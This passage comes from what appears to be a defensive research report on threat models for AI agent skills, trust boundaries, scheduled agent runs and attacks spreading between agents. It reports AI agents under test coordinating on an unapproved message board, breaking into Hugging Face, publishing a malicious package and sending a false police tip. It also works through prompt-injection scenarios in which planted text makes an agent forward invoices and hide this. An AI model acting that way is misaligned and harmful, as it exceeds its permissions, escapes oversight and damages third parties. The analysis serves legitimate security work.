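No attack passed from one agent to another in these cases. The closest thing to such an attack on a working system is a demonstration from August. Lisichkin (2026), of Pillar Security, describes how researchers found a way to attack one agent through another in the public repository of Google's Agent Development Kit, a set of tools for building agents.

Google ran two classes of agents in the code repository for its ADK for Python. Anyone could trigger the agents with few privileges by opening an issue or proposing a change to the code, and researchers showed that an attacker could use them to reach agents with greater privileges. An attacker could have obtained credentials and tampered with proposed changes, according to OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated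 summary. Google deleted the vulnerable workflows and fixed the flaws.

This is the confused deputy problem with an extra step. A stranger has no authority over the privileged agent, but the agent that reads the stranger's message can give the privileged agent tasks. Restricting the reading agent's permissions would not be enough if it could still act through the privileged agent. Because many teams use the kit to build their own agents, tampering with its code could also have become a supply-chain attack on those teams.

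Lisichkin calls the case the first practical example of agent-to-agent exploitation in a real production environment. A security company has an interest in being first, and attackers don't announce their successes, but the claim is consistent with the lack of evidence for any very successful self-spreading text on Moltbook. The Google case involved a single step between two kinds of agent, so it isn't evidence that a chain like AgentWorm's would survive in ordinary use.

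### The Hugging Face incident

In the largest known case of agents acting together in an attack, agents that OpenAI was testing for their cyber abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July 2026. There was no outside attacker. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July.

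METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

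The boundary between the agents failed, and so did the boundary between the test and the outside world. A control on either could have limited the damage. Blocking access to Hugging Face could have kept the agents from harming it, even if they still plotted on the board, and blocking access to the board would have made coordination much harder.

It would be a mistake to count the 700 agents as infections and report a success rate of 58%, because all of the agents were taking part in a cyber evaluation and many may have had the same reason to attack without persuasion from others. Researchers would have to compare these agents with similar ones that never saw the board to measure how much the messages mattered. Zhang and colleagues' definition of infection is too strict for this case. It requires a worm's text in the agent's instruction file, so a tester who applied it here would probably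 record no infections.

Whether a threat model that begins with an external adversary covers the incident depends on whose model it is. A conventional intruder model fits well for Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents were external adversaries to it. Parnes likewise advises victims to treat such an event as an intrusion and report it as one.

In OpenAI's test, the first harmful step came from an agent that OpenAI itself had started, so a threat model that listed only hostile web pages, poisoned plugins and stolen credentials would not have described what happened. The event fits NIST's definition of a control incident much better. An analyst who wanted to keep the conventional format could list the agent as the attacker, as the US agencies do, with the access its operator had granted.

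An agent that joined after reading the board was responding to text from outside itself, much like an agent that follows malicious instructions in an invoice. Filtering out hostile outsiders would not have helped, because none were involved. The boundary between agents therefore needs the same protection whether the first message came from a criminal or from another agent with a badly chosen plan.

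Other laboratories have had incidents without an outside attacker. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI during a misconfigured test, and that the package ran on 15 systems (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). According to Parnes, the models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the test machines connected to the internet. The people who installed the package faced an ordinary supply-chain attack. They could not tell that a model had published it, and knowing this would not have changed their defences.

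### How the cases compare

The table compares the main cases on the features that a threat model would have to describe.

| Case | What changed after review or listing | What ran without fresh approval | Did it move between agents? | Evidence of harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| skills.sh campaign | A setup document inside the skills | An installation script, from 30 July | No | Credential theft in test runs, with an unknown number of victims |
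| AIR's demonstration skill | A web page that the skill linked to | Steps that the skill told the agent to handle alone | No | Email addresses from 26,000 agents, by AIR's count |
| Plugin4Shell | The code behind a reviewed pin | Background plugin updates | No | Test exploits only |
| Axios compromise | A component of a trusted library | An installation script | No | Malware on real machines, with no count for OpenClaw |
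| Google's repository | Nothing | Agents that any user could start | Yes, in one step | A demonstration |
| Hugging Face incident | Nothing | Agents under test | Yes, through a shared board | A real break-in |

In four of the six cases, something changed after people had reason to trust it. ClawHavoc's skills, however, were already malicious when they were listed, and Koi had counted 824 malicious skills on ClawHub by 16 February. Scanning skills when they are listed is a sensible defence against that kind of campaign, but it does little against a publisher who waits six days before making a malicious change.

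The four cases need different fixes, however. Pinning a clean version of Axios would have protected an owner from the poisoned releases, and pinning an early version of the Paperclip skills would also have worked. Pinning has no effect on a linked web page. It appeared to protect against Plugin4Shell but didn't until the agent's maker added the missing check. A study that finds pinning effective against "supply-chain attacks" therefore needs to specify where the change takes place.

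Approval also means something different in each case. Developers who installed Axios had agreed to add a library, but probably not to run a stranger's script. People who installed AIR's skill had agreed to let an agent build a web page, and the skill installed software under that consent. With Plugin4Shell, the owner might have approved a plugin months earlier. All of them had approved something, so recording only whether the owner consented would not reveal the problem.

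### Missing rates and unnoticed incidents

Case reports can prove that an attack is possible, and sometimes that it happened, but they rarely show how often. Calculating a rate requires a denominator, such as the number of agents that loaded a skill, whether or not anything went wrong. Zenity has a count of installs but not of victims, and AIR has its own count of agents reached but not of agents that loaded the skill and ignored the link.

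The Axios case is a partial exception. The cloud security company Wiz saw the malicious code run in 3% of affected environments, according to Help Net Security. Wiz could calculate this because it monitors many organisations, including those where nothing happened. But the figure describes cloud and software-development environments in general, and OpenClaw owners may be better or worse protected. Datadog found that bugs in the malware limited what it could do on Windows and Linux, so running the code did not always give the attacker full control.

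People don't agree on how many incidents have occurred during training and evaluation. According to Parnes, four AI laboratories disclosed about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026. His own tally, drawn from their reports and other documented cases, is over 80, and he estimates that about half reached an outside party. Neither count gives an incident rate, because it is unclear whether the laboratories ran thousands of tests or millions.

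Unnoticed incidents are harder still to estimate, and several of the known ones nearly stayed unnoticed. Zenity's researchers found the skills.sh campaign while looking for material for a talk. The Axios malware replaced its own traces with a clean file. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, Parnes reports, and OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. Organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, which would have left an Australian investigator six days to examine them. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. By then, a company with the same 90-day limit would have deleted the records.

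## Specifying plugins and trust boundaries

Developers of ordinary software faced hijacked accounts, lookalike packages and malicious updates long before agents existed. They now have tools that show where a package came from and whether anyone has altered it, and a threat model for plugins can reuse much of this work. But a skill's instructions can be harmful even if its files are genuine, and an agent may fetch more instructions or code after starting a task.

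### What signatures, provenance and pins prove

An owner who wants to be sure of installing the real version of a mail program can use a signature to check who published it. Sigstore, a service for signing software, has the developer log in through a provider such as Google or GitHub, then issues a certificate that ties the signature to that login. Public logs record the certificate and the signature. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a valid signature shows that the signer had logged in with that identity at the time of signing. It doesn't show that the signer was the rightful user of the account, or that the software is any good. The owner still needs a policy on whose signatures to accept for which programs.

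SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of industry guidelines, covers how the developer built the program. It relies on provenance, a record of the source code and build system that produced a package. At the higher levels, the build system signs the record, which makes it much harder to forge. The owner's software then compares the record with the expected values. If the mail program should come from the project's official repository but the record lists a copy of that repository, the software rejects the package.

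SLSA does not address producers who publish malicious software on purpose. The attacker who copied Paperclip's repository in July could have supplied flawless provenance for the copied skills. That provenance would have named the attacker's repository, but this would have helped only people who knew the real repository's name.

Pinning fixes which version the owner installs. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* recommends pinning the components of a build by digest (hash) rather than by version number. Somebody may be able to attach the same version number to different files. Software calculates a hash from the files themselves, so changing the files changes the hash. A matching hash proves that the owner has the files somebody chose earlier, but not that the choice was a good one.

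*Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022) lists 107 ways to get malicious code into open-source software and matches them with 33 safeguards. *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Ladisa, 2023) lists 117. The attacks form a tree with three main branches: publishing a new malicious package, choosing a name that people will confuse with a legitimate package, and corrupting a legitimate package. The attacker starts with only public information and is neither a maintainer of the targeted project nor an employee of a company that hosts it. This scope excludes a trusted maintainer who turns dishonest but includes an outsider who persuades a project to make them a maintainer.

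Ladisa and colleagues also asked 17 experts to rate the safeguards from 1 to 5 for usefulness and cost. Version pinning scored 3.7 for usefulness and 2.2 for cost, one of the three best ratios. Code signing was rated equally useful but more costly (3.1), and sandboxing slightly more useful (3.9) but much more costly (4.2). These are opinions about ordinary packages, but they help explain why people choose pinning first.

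### The case that these tools are enough

Several of the 2026 incidents happened because nobody used the available checks. Software that required provenance from Axios's usual release process could have rejected the poisoned releases, and the four coding agents in the Plugin4Shell case could have compared the code they installed with the pin.

In January 2026, the security company SafeDep demonstrated an attack with an equally simple remedy. A skill's script named a component without fixing its version, so an attacker could publish a malicious version after the skill had passed review. A scanner could not have caught this during the review because the malicious code did not yet exist. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* concludes that pinning the version would prevent this attack with almost no burden on the skill's author.

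Defenders of conventional tools can also point out that signing never proved ordinary code harmless. Somebody has to review the code, and the signature and hash then let others rely on that review. This works just as well for a file of English instructions as for a Python script. A marketplace could have people read each skill, require authors to include copies of any documents the skill needs, and list only skills with pinned components. An agent could refuse to install anything else.

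Even critics of the skill format accept part of this argument. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* identifies 19 ways to attack the format and assesses how feasible a remedy is for each. It judges that nine could be mitigated without changing the format's specification, eight would require changing it, and two have no known solution.

### What makes skills harder

The reply to this argument is that reviewers have less to rely on with skills than with ordinary software, because skills have no typed interface. A typed interface lists every operation a plugin offers and the kind of input each one accepts. ChatGPT's plugins, which OpenAI shut down in April 2024, had one. A mail plugin could have offered a single operation that took a sender's name and returned that sender's invoices, and the model could not have called anything else in the plugin. Plugins ran on their publishers' servers, so their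 code couldn't access the user's files.

In a skill, the instructions are free text, and the agent may do anything they ask. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* expresses the problem with two sets. A contains every action the agent can take, and D contains the actions that the skill declares. For a mail skill on a machine without a sandbox, the sets might be

A = {read mail, send mail, edit files, run programs}

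D = {read mail}

A \ D = {send mail, edit files, run programs}

The last line lists the actions that the skill can direct but does not declare. The owner agreed to D but granted A, and signing the skill's files does not reduce the difference. In December 2025, researchers at Cato Networks demonstrated the risk with a skill presented as a tool for converting images to GIFs. Its script downloaded and ran real ransomware, while only the script's harmless output reached the model.

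The format lets authors list the tools a skill may use, but the specification doesn't require anyone to enforce the list. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses the list when authorising tools, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, doesn't read it. If a reviewer tests a skill in Claude Code and the owner runs it in an agent built with the SDK, a restriction the reviewer relied on may no longer apply.

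Restoring typed interfaces would help, but it wouldn't be enough. MCP tool servers have them, and a server on the owner's machine can still open files that its interface doesn't list. Typed interfaces are also harder to write than the free text used in skills. ChatGPT's plugins relied on them and attracted few developers, partly because writing a plugin required knowing how to program and partly because a list of operations can't easily describe a long procedure.

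Another difficulty is that the owner approves a skill once, when installing it, and the approval covers every action in every later session. The approval is tied to the skill's name, not to a particular version of its files, so it still applies after somebody changes them. Agents could instead tie each approval to a hash of the files and ask again after every update. People who see too many prompts tend to accept them without reading, so *Towards Secure Agent Skills* suggests asking only when the change in the skill's behaviour passes a set threshold. That change would be hard to measure for a text file, because an attacker may need to add only one sentence, and reviewers already struggle to work out what such a sentence would make an agent do.

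Agents also choose some of their components while they work. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on running agents, describes an agent that books travel to a conference in Berlin. While searching for hotels, the agent finds a blog that promises a corporate discount through an outside service. It then downloads and runs a Python library that the blog recommends. Nobody had pinned the library because nobody knew the agent would need it.

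The review divides the use of a tool into three steps. In discovery, the agent turns an intention, such as getting a discount, into the name of a tool. In implementation, it fetches the tool's code. In invocation, it runs the code with certain inputs and credentials. Signatures protect implementation, but if an attacker has already manipulated discovery, the agent requests the attacker's library, and the signature is valid because the attacker signed it.

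Attackers sometimes don't need a blog, because language models invent plausible names for packages that don't exist. The same names recur, so an attacker can register one and wait for someone to install it. The security company Aikido found skills whose instructions ran packages under invented names that other people later registered.

An owner could limit the travel agent to a fixed list of pinned libraries. This would be sensible for a company that books the same few hotels, but it would rule out much of the work for an agent that has to deal with unfamiliar websites. Yang, Yang and colleagues want cryptographic proof of a tool's origin before an agent runs it, so they aren't arguing against signatures.

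The lasting approval is largely a design choice that developers could reverse. The missing interface and the components chosen at run time are harder to fix because they also make agents flexible. Signing and pinning are worth having in any case, so a threat model should assume that people use them properly and specify which attacks remain.

### Fields for a plugin

The template in this part and the next is a new synthesis, not a published standard. It supplements the general parts of a threat model, such as the asset and the success criterion, with additional fields. Each field is there because at least one incident, test or study was hard to interpret without it.

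| Field | What to record | Evidence that it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contents | The description, instructions, scripts, components and links | AIR found that 17,822 of 142,836 published skills link to outside instructions that may change |
| Attacker's position | Publisher, hijacked maintainer, marketplace or linked content | Pinning protected against some of these in 2026 and not others |
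| Stage | Publish, review, install, load, run, update or remove | The copied Paperclip skills were harmless for six days after listing |
| Privileges inherited | What the plugin can do, in which agent and with which settings | The same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API and can run with the user's full privileges in Claude Code |
| Changes after review | Everything that can differ from what the reviewer saw | In SafeDep's demonstration, the skill's own files never changed |

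A reviewer with a complete list of contents knows where to look. An attack in a skill's one-line description can reach more sessions than one in its long instructions, because the description loads even if the agent never uses the skill. Reviewers may still skim the description and concentrate on the instructions. The list should also include links. AIR's figure is about one skill in eight, though most of those links are probably harmless and AIR sells protection against them.

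The attacker's position largely determines which conventional check will work, as the next table shows.

| Attacker's position | Does a signature stop the attack? | Does a pinned hash stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dishonest publisher | No, because the publisher signs the malicious skill | Only if the harm comes in a later update |
| Hijacked maintainer | No, if the attacker can also log in to sign | Yes, for owners who pinned a clean version |
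| Marketplace that serves altered files | Yes, if the owner knows whose signature to expect | Yes, if the hash comes from somewhere else |
| Linked content | No | No |

A study that reports only a "supply-chain attack" could belong in any of these rows. The taxonomy by Ladisa and colleagues has much finer categories for the hijacked maintainer, such as a stolen password or a compromised computer, and analysts who need them can use them. But it excludes insiders, including the marketplace's own staff, and it covers code that an attacker places in a package. It was not designed for a web page that an agent reads as instructions.

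The stage matters because a defence may act too early or too late. Scanning at publication can't detect a change made a week later. Removal needs its own entry because a marketplace can delete a listing but not the copies on owners' machines, and the skill format has no way to notify people who installed the skill. A test of removal should therefore measure how many copies still run, as well as how quickly the listing disappears.

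A record of a plugin's privileges needs to name the agent and its settings, because the plugin's files don't determine those privileges. For example, "This skill can read the owner's mail" is incomplete if the skill can also run programs on one platform but not on another.

Four positions and seven stages give 28 combinations before counting privileges, and no study could test them all. The template only requires researchers to state which ones their study covers. People may also fill in the same field differently. Before Ladisa and colleagues showed experts their whole taxonomy, they asked them to sort attacks into its top-level categories. Of 311 answers, 75% matched the researchers' own. That is a respectable share, but specialists in a mature subject still misplaced a quarter of their answers. Anyone proposing a template for agents should run the same kind of test before asking people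 to adopt it.

### Fields for a trust boundary

OpenClaw's maintainers and two academic teams used the word "boundary" for different things on the same platform. Six fields would make such lists comparable.

| Field | What to record | Evidence that it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Who can write or alter what arrives | OpenClaw once accepted commands from anyone who took a permitted user's display name |
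| Destination | Which part receives it, and with whose authority that part acts | AgentWorm moved from chat messages into a file that loads in every session |
| What crosses | Text, code, credentials or commands | Hostile text reached OpenClaw agents in folder names and log headers |
| Check | The exact property that somebody or something verifies, and when | Plugin4Shell's targets requested a reviewed version without verifying what they received |
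| Enforcer | Code, a model's judgement or a person | A warning reduced AgentWorm's success rate to 37%, while the sandbox stopped the worm |
| Default | Whether the check is on when the owner changes nothing | None of 82 public OpenClaw configurations enabled the sandbox |

A list of trust boundaries has to record when each check happens. Researchers at Check Point found that a malicious code repository could make Claude Code run commands before asking whether the user trusted the repository. By the time a user answered "no", the commands would already have run. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw. A list that recorded only "user approves the repository" would have looked the same before and after the fix.

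The default matters because owners may not know which protections they have. Ladisa and colleagues surveyed 134 software developers, and most did not know whether they were protected against most of the main kinds of supply-chain attack. People who install an agent at home are unlikely to know more than these professionals. A threat model that assumes an optional sandbox is turned on applies only to the few owners who turned it on.

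Existing lists most need a field for the enforcer. Suppose two agents each resist a hostile invoice in all 100 tests. The first has a mail tool that blocks mail to any address outside the owner's contacts. The second has an unrestricted mail tool and relies on its model not to follow the invoice's instructions. If the attacker rewrites the invoice, the first agent's tool will still block mail to an address outside the contacts, but the second agent's behavior is unknown until someone tests the new wording.

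The model passed all 100 tests, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, if 10,000 owners received the invoice, 300 could lose data, even if the attacker never improved the invoice.

A single score for a model can be misleading too, because AgentWorm's success against GLM-5 depended heavily on which harmful task the message carried. The protection can also change when the owner switches models, even if the agent's code stays the same.

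Checks in code fail too, as OpenClaw's filter for the `sort` program did. But a tester can reproduce such a mistake every time, a developer can repair it, and the repair holds for everyone who installs it. When an invoice misleads a model, a developer can train or instruct the model to resist that invoice and still not know how it will respond to the next one. Calling both the code check and the model's resistance "input validation" hides this difference from the owner who has to decide how much access to grant.

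Many checks combine the two, as OpenClaw's markers for outside content do. The entry should name whichever part makes the final decision, which for OpenClaw's markers is the model. It should also record the model's version, the kind of attack tested, the number of trials and the success rate, which another tester would need to repeat the measurement.

For some tasks, such as deciding whether an email is really from a colleague in trouble, no simple rule exists and a good model may do better than code, so recording a check as "model" is not a criticism of the product. The label lets the owner see where to add a firmer limit behind the check if a mistake would be serious.

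### A skill whose linked page changes

The following example fills in the whole template. It resembles AIR's demonstration, except that the publisher is honest. The publisher uploads a skill to ClawHub. The skill finds invoices in the owner's mail, and its instructions tell the agent to consult an online guide to different mail providers. A reviewer reads the skill and the guide and finds nothing wrong. The owner installs the skill on OpenClaw and adds software that checks the skill's files against the hash of the reviewed version.

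A year later, the publisher stops paying for the guide's web address. An attacker registers the address and republishes the guide with a one-sentence instruction added for the agent to send a copy of each invoice to an outside address for verification. Ladisa and colleagues call the reuse of abandoned names and web addresses "dangling references" in their list of attacks.

| Field | Entry for the invoice skill |
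| --- | --- |
| Asset | The owner's invoices |
| Contents | A description, instructions and one link, with no scripts or other components |
| Attacker's position | Linked content: the attacker controls the guide, but not the publisher's account or ClawHub |
| Attacker's knowledge | The public text of the skill, but not which model the owner uses |
| Attacker's goal | Copies of the owner's invoices |
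| Stage | Run, when the agent opens the guide |
| Privileges inherited | The owner's mail account and, without a sandbox, the owner's files and command line |
| Changes after review | The guide, at any time |
| Success criterion | At least one invoice arrives at the attacker's address |
| Exclusions | A dishonest publisher, and malware already on the machine |

The attack crosses or bypasses five boundaries on its way to the invoice.

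| From and to | What crosses | Check | Enforcer | On by default? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publisher to ClawHub | The skill's files | The age of the publisher's account, and scans for malicious content | Code and a model | Yes |
| ClawHub to the owner's machine | The skill's files | The files match the reviewed hash | Code | No, the owner added it |
| Guide to the context window | The guide's current text | Markers label the text as outside content, but nothing compares it with the reviewed guide | The model | Yes |
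| Model to the mail program | A command to send the invoice | A list of permitted commands, and approval prompts | Code and a person | No |
| Mail program to the attacker | The invoice | None | Nothing | Not applicable |

The checks in the first two rows correctly pass, since the publisher is honest, the files are clean and the hash still matches, but they do not protect the invoices. On default settings, the safety of the invoices depends entirely on the third row, where the model has to choose between a label that marks the guide as untrusted and a skill that tells it to follow the guide. An owner who knew only that the skill was reviewed, scanned and pinned would reasonably expect more protection.

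The tables also help in choosing a repair. In the simplest one, the publisher puts a copy of the guide in the skill's folder. The hash then covers the guide, and an attacker who controls the old web address can't alter the copy. This works well for a guide that rarely changes.

If the guide has to stay current, the owner's software could store a hash of the page and pause the skill when the page changes. But a page that displays today's date would change every day, and the owner would soon stop reading the warnings. In that case, a check in the last row would be better, such as letting the agent send mail only to known contacts. The owner would have to approve the first message to a new accountant, but that is little extra work if new recipients are rare.

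A tester could run the skill 100 times with the original guide and 100 times with the altered one, on a named model with default settings. The tester should report how many times an invoice reached the outside address and how many times the agent completed its ordinary work. The tester should count invoices at that address rather than rely on the agent's own records. In February 2026, the security company Mitiga demonstrated a skill that copied a developer's entire codebase to an outside server and left the audit log empty.

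The advice would change if the attacker were a dishonest publisher. Such a publisher could put the malicious sentence in the guide from the start, so moving the guide into the skill's folder would only preserve the attack under a valid hash. The limit on recipients would still work, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the sentence.

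## Specifying automated execution and spread

A tester starts each run of the invoice skill and watches what happens. On an owner's machine, a timer, a new file or a restart can start a run while nobody is watching, and the agent may pass what it reads to other agents before anyone checks. The template therefore needs additional fields to cover automated execution and spread.

### How agents start work by themselves

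OpenClaw has several ways to set an agent working without a new request from its owner.

| Mechanism | What starts it | What runs | If the owner changes nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Periodic check | The clock, usually every 30 minutes | The agent | On for one agent after setup |
| Scheduled job | A set time or interval | The agent, a command or a script | No jobs until someone creates one |
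| Condition watcher | A script detects a change | Usually the agent | No watchers until someone creates one |
| Watched command | A program finishes or prints a line | Usually the agent | None until someone creates one |
| Start-up file | The gateway starts | The agent | Off |

The periodic check replaces OpenClaw's heartbeat. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, setup creates one such job, and the agent sends its owner a direct message with anything worth reporting.

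A condition watcher is a small script that looks for a change, such as a failed software test, and starts the agent if it finds one. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* allows the script to run every 30 seconds and make up to five tool calls each time. A job can also follow the output of a running program, and OpenClaw adds any new lines to the message it gives the agent. A stranger whose text ends up in that output could therefore start the agent and write part of its input.

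The agent carries out the instructions in the start-up file, BOOT.md, each time the gateway starts, according to OpenClaw's *Bundled hooks*. Unlike AGENTS.md, BOOT.md starts its own session. Owners have to switch this feature on, as OpenClaw's *BOOT.md template* explains.

Automatic updates, such as the background plugin updates in Claude Code and Codex, also let new instructions arrive unattended, at a moment the publisher chooses.

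Standing approvals let a run continue past a point where it would otherwise have stopped. OpenClaw's *Standing orders* describes how owners can give an agent "permanent operating authority" for a type of work by writing rules in AGENTS.md. In one of its examples, the owner reviews every social media post for 30 days, and after that the agent posts by itself. An attacker who could influence the posts would only have to wait for the 30 days to end to get them published without review. The rules are plain text that the model reads, so an approval requirement written there works only if the model follows it.

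### Fields for automated execution

| Field | What to record | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | The event that starts a run, and who can cause it | A line in a program's log can start an OpenClaw job |
| Frequency | The usual interval and the shortest one possible | OpenClaw's periodic check runs every 30 minutes, but a watcher can run every 30 seconds |
| Authority used | The tools and credentials available to the run | Two jobs with the same instructions can have different tools |
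| Confirmation | Whether a person approved this action, an earlier one, the whole job or nothing | One tap on "Always allow" can cover every later run |
| Persistence | Everything that survives a restart | OpenClaw keeps jobs, their notes and their history in a database |
| Time to notice | When a person would next see evidence, and whether it would reveal the problem | A successful theft causes no error message |

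What an OpenClaw job can do depends on who created it. According to OpenClaw's *Automation payloads*, a job created by an agent can use only the tools the agent had when it created the job, and the agent cannot add more later. If the owner creates a job without listing any tools, the job can use all of them. Only an administrator can create jobs that run a command directly on the gateway's machine, and these jobs bypass the agent's approval rules.

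Researchers often record confirmation as a yes or no, which leaves out most of what a tester needs to know. In *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) offer a better scale for coding agents, with six levels of autonomy, from 0 to 5, based on what a person still has to approve. At level 3 the person approves individual commands or risky steps, and at level 4 only the finished result. They point out that one product can operate at different levels depending on how people use it, so a threat model has to describe the setup as well as the product.

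Even at level 3, approvals vary in scope. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* describes an "allow once" option. For commands on machines connected to the gateway, this option covers one exact command in one folder and session. If the agent changes the command after asking, OpenClaw rejects the changed command. "Always allow" saves the permission for later. Lecture slides from UT Austin argue for strict approvals that cover one exact action, expire, and become invalid if any detail changes.

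A strict approval rule can delay overnight jobs until someone is awake to approve them. The CoCo agent from Snowflake, a data company, pauses a scheduled run that needs approval, unless the user has chosen to skip approvals. To avoid delays, Snowflake advises users to run each new job once and approve the requests as they appear. The user then gives permission while the data is harmless, and may not be asked again when a hostile email arrives.

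OpenClaw has a similar weakness. *How automations work* explains that the agent describes a job in a plain sentence, waits for the owner to agree, and runs the job once as a test. The maintainers write that the schedule will produce exactly what the owner approves. This may be true of a fixed calculation, but a job that reads new mail every morning gets different input each time. The maintainers describe the confirmation as a question the agent asks in conversation. If only the model enforces this step, a malicious email could make the agent skip it.

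How long an owner takes to notice a harmful job depends on what they can see. OpenClaw alerts the owner when a job fails and disables jobs that keep failing, but neither measure catches a job that successfully sends invoices to a stranger. A condition watcher is harder still to monitor, because OpenClaw adds nothing to the run history when the script reports no change, even if the script misused its tool calls.

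### Forty-eight runs before breakfast

Suppose an owner reviews the agent's work at 8:00 each morning. At 8:05 on Monday, the agent reads a malicious email during its periodic check. Following the email's instructions, it adds a line to the job's scratch, a private note that OpenClaw includes in every later run. The line is an instruction to forward new invoices to an outside address and report nothing. Neither deleting the email nor a restart will remove it.

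If T is the time between reviews and i is the interval between runs, the number of runs before the next review is

T / i = 24 hours / 0.5 hours = 48

This is the worst case, because the attack starts just after a review. An attack that starts at a random time would average 24 runs. The next table gives the worst case for other schedules. The last column assumes the owner reads the logs once a week, as OpenClaw's maintainers recommend for agents with standing orders.

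| Schedule | Runs before a daily review | Runs before a weekly review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every hour | 24 | 168 |
| Every 30 minutes | 48 | 336 |
| Every 30 minutes, from 9:00 to 22:00 only | 26 | 182 |
| Condition watcher, every 30 seconds | 2,880 | 20,160 |

At five tool calls per run, the watcher could make 14,400 calls before a daily review.

These figures assume that the review always reveals the problem. If each review independently has a probability q of revealing it, the expected number of runs is

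T / (i × q)

If the owner has a 25% chance of noticing the job at each daily review, it would take four days on average to notice, and the half-hourly job would run 192 times in that period. The real delay could be longer, because an owner who overlooks something one day will probably overlook it the next day for the same reason.

A malicious job that runs more often doesn't necessarily do more harm. If ten invoices arrive during the day, a job that forwards them to an attacker will have sent all ten by the next morning, whether it runs hourly or half-hourly. An agent that deletes the mailbox does all its damage in one run, so a daily review can only help with recovery. More frequent reviews help against ongoing theft, but for deletion the owner needs a backup or a check before the action.

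The run count matters more for spread. If the agent contacts a different agent on every run, it contacts 48 agents before the owner looks. Even if 5% of those contacts succeed, it compromises 2.4 agents on average, which is enough for the attack to grow. A tester who measured the 5% in a single conversation might wrongly conclude that the attack would die out.

### One message through three agents

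A compromise can also spread through a single message. Suppose a stranger writes in a company's support channel that this month's invoices should go to a new auditor, and gives an address. The support agent tells the owner's private agent that a customer wants the invoices sent to that address. The private agent writes the request in its daily log and tells a bookkeeping agent run by the owner's accountant to send the invoices to the auditor, and the bookkeeping agent sends them.

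Nobody forged a message, and every agent identified itself correctly. Both retellings included the address, but the private agent didn't mention that a customer had made the request. The bookkeeping agent therefore received what looked like the owner's decision.

The table fills in the seven fields for spread and gives published work that reports each one.

| Field | Entry for this message | Where researchers report it |
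| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can contact whom | Strangers can write to the support agent, which can write to the private agent, which can write to the bookkeeping agent | Papadopoulos and colleagues tested chains of agents that meet in pairs |
| Channel | The support chat, then messages between agents | Zhang and colleagues give separate results for web pages, skills and messages |
| What counts as compromised | The agent sends an invoice because of the stranger's request | *Share-Borne AI Virus* separates agents that hold the attacker's goal from those that can also spread it |
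| Persistence | In the private agent's log, which it reads again the next day | Zhang and colleagues restarted infected agents five times |
| Change in wording | The address stays the same, but the source disappears | Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a planted belief could turn into a different one |
| Hops tested | Two, between agents | Zhang and colleagues tested up to five, and Zha and Wang three |
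| Outside attacker required | Yes, the stranger | METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, which had none |

The third field can change how many agents count as compromised, even though the stranger has the invoices whichever definition is used. By the definition in the table, one agent is compromised. If an agent counts as compromised when it repeats the stranger's request to another agent, the total is two, because the support agent and the private agent both did so. Zhang and colleagues' definition requires a change to the agent's instruction file, so the total is zero.

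The number of hops also needs a definition, because some researchers might count the stranger's first message as a hop and report three. An entry for the first field should specify whether the researchers measured or assumed how often agents contact each other.

Several general threat models would miss this attack or describe it only in part. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines three attackers: someone who controls outside content, someone who corrupts the supply chain, and a malicious user of a shared system. The stranger fits the first, but the list doesn't include an agent that has been misled and now misleads others. Jha and colleagues list five trust boundaries, none of them specifically between two agents. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) covers communication between agents, with risks such as altered messages and stolen credentials,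 but in this example nobody altered a message after an agent sent it.

The last field would also have exposed a gap in the threat model by Deng and colleagues, where every profile describes an attacker. In one of their case studies, someone asks OpenClaw for a basic security inspection, and the agent changes the firewall and restarts services until the system is inaccessible. No attacker was involved.

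### Tracking origins and limiting delegation

One proposed defence is to record where each instruction came from and keep that record attached as agents pass the instruction on. Ordinary software, not the model, would label the stranger's message as coming from the support channel. When an agent read the message and wrote a new one, the software would copy the label to the new message. The accountant's software could then detect that a stranger had influenced the request and ask the owner before sending anything.

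Deciding which messages should get the label is difficult. Since a model's output doesn't show which text shaped it, the safe rule is to give each new message the label of the least trusted text in the context window. But if the private agent read one outside email in the morning, the software might label everything the agent wrote that day as untrusted, and the warnings would be of little use.

The software must also save the label with each entry in the private agent's log and restore it the next day, because the log is a plain text file and would otherwise lose the label. Xu and Chen similarly note that OpenClaw's workspace files can keep carrying an attacker's influence if nothing tracks their origin. They add that limiting how often a job runs does not replace checking whether the job has been compromised.

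OpenClaw's existing labels for messages from other sessions wouldn't help the bookkeeping agent, because the accountant runs that agent separately and, in any case, the last sender was the private agent. To help, the record would have to include every step and pass between organisations.

Companies may be reluctant to share such a record because it could reveal who their customers are and how their systems work. The accountant would also have to trust the owner's software to label messages accurately, since a digital signature can prove who attached a label but not that the label is true.

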